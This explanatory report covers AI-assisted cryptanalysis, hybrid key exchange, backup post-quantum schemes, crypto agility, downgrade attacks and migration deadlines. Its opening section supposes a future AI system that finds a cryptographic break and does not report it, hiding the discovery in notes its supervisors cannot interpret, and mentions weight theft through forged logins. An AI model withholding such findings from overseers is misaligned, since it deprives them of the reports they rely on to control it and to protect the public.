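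### Cryptanalysis among the risks of advanced AI

The case for treating AI codebreaking as a serious risk depends on how many systems share the same few primitives. A break in P-256 would affect banks, hospitals, power companies and governments at once. It could also expose AI models. Labs can encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with AES, but staff often log in to servers using elliptic-curve keys. An attacker who could forge those logins might be able to copy the weights without breaking AES.

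A future AI system could also be the first to find a break. If it didn't report the break, supervisors without specialist knowledge, like the person who ran the HAWK project, might not recognise the discovery in its notes. The system would still need computing power and access to outside systems to exploit the break, so ordinary restrictions on AI agents would limit this danger.

A complete collapse of security is unlikely. Symmetric ciphers and hash-based signatures would probably survive, and most criminals would still find it easier to exploit software bugs or steal passwords. Defenders can also use AI to find weak schemes before attackers do, as happened with HAWK.

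But defenders have a harder task once a break exists. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems and until 2031 to replace the signatures. NIST plans to shorten its timetable for retiring older schemes. Whether defenders benefit from having the same tools as attackers therefore depends on whether they find the weakness years earlier, or whether the discoverer keeps it secret while they replace the scheme.

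Established AI safety documents have treated this risk mainly as part of cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company must add safeguards, measures cyber risk by a model's ability to automate attacks and to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, also focused on attacks against software and networks. A new algorithm for discrete logarithms fits these categories poorly because a model could discover it without attacking any computer.

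AI codebreaking should count among the serious risks of advanced AI, mainly because of the threat to public-key cryptography. In the most damaging realistic case, one government or company spends years secretly using an efficient attack on a common scheme. A published attack would cause disruption and expose old recordings of encrypted traffic, but it would give everyone a reason to stop using the broken scheme.

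## Designing systems to survive a break

Nobody can prove that a public-key scheme is safe, so engineers have to plan for one to fail. They can run two schemes together, keep alternatives ready that are based on different mathematical problems, and build systems that can change algorithms quickly.

### Combining two key exchanges

In the most common hybrid, a browser and a server run X25519 and ML-KEM-768 side by side. The browser sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte curve point. The server replies with a 1,088-byte ciphertext and its own 32-byte point. Each exchange produces a 32-byte secret, and TLS joins the two and hashes them with the messages sent so far:

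working keys = hash(ML-KEM secret ‖ X25519 secret, all messages so far)

A hybrid key exchange can hash an ML-KEM secret and an X25519 secret together to produce a key. If an attacker breaks X25519 and learns its secret, the ML-KEM secret still has 2^256 possible values. A sound hash function gives an unrelated result for each, so knowing half the input doesn't help. The same is true if ML-KEM breaks and X25519 holds. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026) states the goal as security even if attackers defeat all but one of the components.

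Even if both schemes are perfect, combining their secrets with a simple XOR fails in the stricter security game, in which the attacker may request decryptions of anything except the challenge itself. The challenge is a pair of ciphertexts that hide secrets k and m, and the attacker wants k XOR m. The attacker replaces the second ciphertext with a new one whose secret they chose, submits the pair, and works out k from the reply. Replacing the first ciphertext instead reveals m.

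Hashing prevents this. In a mailing-list thread started by Damodaran (2026), *TLS1.3 hybrid implementation*, Bas Westerbaan, who helped write the TLS standard for these hybrids, explained that joining the secrets is enough in TLS 1.3 because the final keys also depend on the public keys and ciphertexts. An altered ciphertext therefore produces unrelated keys.

### How much a hybrid helps

Suppose, with invented odds, that ML-KEM has a 5% chance of failing during a secret's lifetime and X25519 has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. If there is a 2% chance that a single discovery breaks both, the chance that both fail rises to about 2.2%. If every discovery that breaks ML-KEM also breaks X25519, that chance is 5%, and the hybrid is no safer than ML-KEM alone.

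A large quantum computer would break X25519, so the hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM against an attacker who has one. X25519 still protects against an attacker who exploits a flaw in ML-KEM with ordinary computers. That protection may be weaker than designers expected, because X25519 uses one of the 256-bit curves that came under suspicion in December 2026. Westerbaan and Stebila also define a hybrid of ML-KEM-1024 with the larger curve P-384, which the NSA did not tell operators to remove.

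Hybrids have already proved useful once. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, always combined with X25519. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections would still have had to break X25519 to read them.

Most ML-KEM connections on the web are hybrids. Ryan notes that the messaging services Signal and iMessage and the remote-login program OpenSSH also use ML-KEM, but that few protocols use the new signature schemes yet. A hybrid key exchange doesn't protect the server's certificate, which normally still carries an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. A verifier for hybrid signatures would have to require both signatures, because accepting either one would make the hybrid only as strong as the weaker scheme.

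### The dispute over hybrids

Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies recommend hybrids. The NSA trusts ML-KEM-1024 by itself and does not require a second scheme. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has treated hybrids as a temporary step towards using post-quantum schemes alone. NIST allows them, but warns of added complexity, security risks and costs, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

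Supporters of a single scheme argue that a hybrid adds code, options to test and a second migration when the older scheme is retired. A memory bug like Heartbleed in either half could expose the secrets of both. Supporters of hybrids, including Daniel J. Bernstein, reply that it makes little sense to remove a working scheme while its replacement is still being tested.

For key exchange, supporters of hybrids have the better case. X25519 adds only 64 bytes to ML-KEM-768's 2,272, browsers have included X25519 code for years, and AI-assisted research in 2026 weakened confidence in both algorithms. The case is less clear for signatures, because certificates, devices and verification software would all have to handle two schemes at once.

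Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, a useful hybrid will need two post-quantum schemes that rest on different problems.

### Alternatives to structured lattices

Several candidates exist for that second scheme, but all take more space. The table compares versions with about the same security level as ML-KEM-768.

| Scheme | What an attacker must do | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
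|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Solve noisy equations with a repeating structure | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| HQC | Correct errors in a code with a repeating structure | About 4,500 | About 9,000 |
| FrodoKEM | Solve noisy equations without that structure | 15,632 | About 15,800 |
| Classic McEliece | Correct errors in a disguised code | 524,160 | 156 |
| ML-DSA-65 (signatures) | Solve structured lattice problems | 1,952 | 3,309 |
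| SLH-DSA (signatures) | Defeat a hash function | 48 | 16,224 or 35,664 |

HQC and Classic McEliece use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct any bits that flip in transit. Correcting errors is quick for a code with a special design but appears very hard for one that looks random. In Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, the key's owner publishes a specially designed code disguised to look random. The sender hides a secret in a pattern of errors, and only the key's owner knows the quick way to find them.

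The version in the table hides 96 errors among 4,608 bits. The simplest attack guesses 3,360 positions that contain no errors and solves linear equations for the rest. About one guess in 2^185 succeeds. Better methods need fewer steps, but after nearly five decades of research, none comes close to breaking the scheme. Its weakness is the half-megabyte public key, which is too large to send with every web page but tolerable for a private network that downloads it once. The VPN company Mullvad has combined McEliece with Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM.

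HQC is much smaller because it describes its code with a few long rows and makes the other rows by shifting those, much as ML-KEM does with its lists. A new way to exploit this symmetry might threaten both. FrodoKEM avoids the symmetry but still relies on learning with errors. All four encryption schemes hide secrets in linear equations with errors, so a sufficiently general method for solving such equations could affect all of them. The schemes are different enough to be useful as backups, but it would be too optimistic to treat their failures as independent.

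Hash-based signatures are a safer alternative. To sign one bit, a signer first picks two random strings and publishes their hashes, then reveals the first string to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. A forger would have to find an input that matches a published hash. Signing a 256-bit message digest reveals 256 strings of 32 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, and the key cannot safely be reused. SLH-DSA shortens the encoding and uses trees of hashes to link a vast number of such keys to one small public key.

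The large signatures are a problem for some uses. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, warns that even ML-DSA's signatures may be too large for GPS and for messages between vehicles. SLH-DSA's signatures are about five times as large or more. In April 2026, NIST published a draft with additional versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of messages.

The official backups are also incomplete. NIST chose HQC as a key-exchange backup in March 2025 and expected a draft standard in about a year. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that the standard was still unfinished in October 2026 and that NIST had no plans for another such backup. The NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, though it allows other hash-based schemes for signing firmware and software. If somebody broke structured lattices now, American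 agencies would have a finished replacement for signatures but none for key exchange.

### If all public-key encryption failed

In Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's hypothetical world without public key agreement, hash-based signatures would still work, so a phone could check that a software update was genuine. But it would be hard to give two strangers a shared key.

People can share keys in advance. Mobile networks already do this, since each SIM card contains a key that the operator also holds. But if every pair in a group of 1,000 people needed its own key, the group would need 499,500 keys.

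A trusted key server reduces that to 1,000, because each person shares one key with the server. When Alice wants to talk to Bob, the server creates a new key and sends each of them a copy, encrypted with the key it shares with that person. Kerberos, a login system used on many company networks, works this way. The server can read everything. To prevent this, Alice and Bob might instead get a key from each of three servers run by different organisations and hash the keys together, so that an eavesdropper would need all three.

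Another weakness of shared keys is that a thief who steals one can decrypt recordings of past messages encrypted with it. To prevent this, both sides can replace the key with its hash after each session and delete the original. A thief who steals the new key then can't recover the earlier ones, because nobody can run a good hash function backwards.

Merkle's hash-based key exchange would still let two strangers agree on a key, but each would have to send about 2^64 hashes, or 590 million terabytes, to force an attacker to take 2^128 steps. Buying from an unfamiliar online store would therefore depend on an intermediary, such as a bank or phone company, that already shared a key with both sides.

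### Replacing algorithms quickly

NIST defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping systems running. Its guidance, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers methods such as keeping cryptography separate from the rest of a program and storing the choice of algorithm in a settings file (summarised in PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*). An application can then request a secure connection without naming a cipher.

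Replacing a broken algorithm works well for software that updates itself. Certificates are harder to change, because a browser trusts a website's certificate only if it can trace that certificate to a root certificate already stored on the device, and some roots are valid for 20 years or more. Bank cards and industrial controllers may have an algorithm fixed in a chip, or too little memory for a larger key.

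Firmware updates are the first thing to secure, because a device normally checks each update with the signature scheme it already has. If attackers can forge signatures in that scheme, they can send a fake update before the manufacturer sends the real one. A device that checks updates with a hash-based signature can still safely receive replacements for its other cryptographic algorithms if those are broken.

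Past migrations took a long time:

- The US government adopted AES in 2001 but allowed triple DES, a strengthened form of the older cipher, for encryption until the end of 2023.
- Researchers published the attack on SHA-1 in 2005. The main browsers stopped accepting certificates that used it in 2017, and NIST plans to retire the function completely only at the end of 2030.

About 70% of Cloudflare's browser traffic used ML-KEM just over two years after NIST standardised it. A few companies control most browsers and much of the infrastructure that serves websites, so they could switch it on for nearly everyone, which few other industries can do. NIST estimates that full adoption of post-quantum cryptography could take 10 to 20 years. EconoTimes reports that government auditors found none of 24 US agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices they reviewed.

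### Downgrade attacks

A system that can switch to a better algorithm may also let an attacker switch it to a worse one. Logjam exploited servers that still offered export-grade keys. In 2014, browsers that failed to connect retried with an older version of the protocol. That year, Google researchers described POODLE, an attack that made connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, an 18-year-old protocol with a flaw that let the attacker recover login cookies.

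The server's signature, which stops Logjam in TLS 1.3, also stops an attacker from secretly removing ML-KEM from the browser's list of options. This protection works only while the signature scheme is secure. Administrators therefore have to turn off old algorithms as well as add new ones, even though that cuts off customers with old devices.

Some designers avoid negotiation. The VPN protocol WireGuard has one fixed set of algorithms, so an attacker can't force a connection to use a weaker one. But if one of the algorithms breaks, everyone has to install a new version. That works better for a company that manages every device on its network than for the web.

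### Dates for retiring RSA and elliptic curves

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's final timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves. It deprecates them after 2030, meaning users may continue at their own risk, and disallows them after 2035. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker key sizes in 2030, but the final version covers every approved size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). The final version also confirms that hybrid key exchange can pass the government's product testing.

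Other deadlines apply to particular systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the NSA's purchasing rule, and *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (KBY Technologies, 2026) gives the British target.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 31 December 2030 | The most important US federal systems must have post-quantum key exchange |
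| 1 January 2031 | UK organisations should have finished their highest-priority changes |
| 31 December 2031 | The most important US federal systems must have post-quantum signatures |
| End of 2035 | NIST's approval of RSA and elliptic curves ends |

Officials set these dates with quantum computers in mind, before AI companies disclosed weaknesses in current cryptography. The re-evaluation that NIST called for on 3 December may bring the later dates forward.

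### Advice after the lattice papers

No major agency told users to abandon ML-KEM or ML-DSA after Anthropic published its quantum attack on structured lattices. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level each system can support. Moving from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024 adds only 864 bytes to a key exchange. CIRG also strongly urged NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes based on diverse designs, even less efficient ones, but NIST has no plans beyond HQC.

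Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance of 2 December left the lattice standards unchanged. The agency told operators to list their public-key algorithms, identify equipment they can't update and move to TLS 1.3. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the eight companies that backed the guidance as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Anthropic itself advised continuing to migrate, with hybrids and systems that can switch algorithms quickly.

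The NCSC first told organisations to continue on its existing timelines, according to Woollacott's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (2026). Within days, after the NSA's warning, it called for urgent action but kept the same deadlines, and its chief executive still wanted a "measured approach" for most users. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) describes agility as an important part of the transition.

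Ryan, of Trail of Bits, advised people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing right now. This sounds the least like the other advice, but the calls for speed are for people who still depend on RSA or elliptic curves alone. Ryan told those still planning a move to wait for guidance from standards bodies, and NIST supplied it two days later.

### Traffic already recorded

None of these measures protects a message that an attacker has already copied. If a hospital re-encrypts its archive with a new algorithm, the attacker's copy keeps the old encryption. A hospital that relies on elliptic curves until 2031 and must keep records private for 30 years needs those curves to remain unbroken until 2061.

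Hybrid encryption helps protect only messages sent after the switch, and a later break of both of its component algorithms would expose those too. Organisations can make recorded passwords and access keys worthless by replacing them, but they can't change a patient's medical history or an informant's name, so systems that carry such information should switch first.
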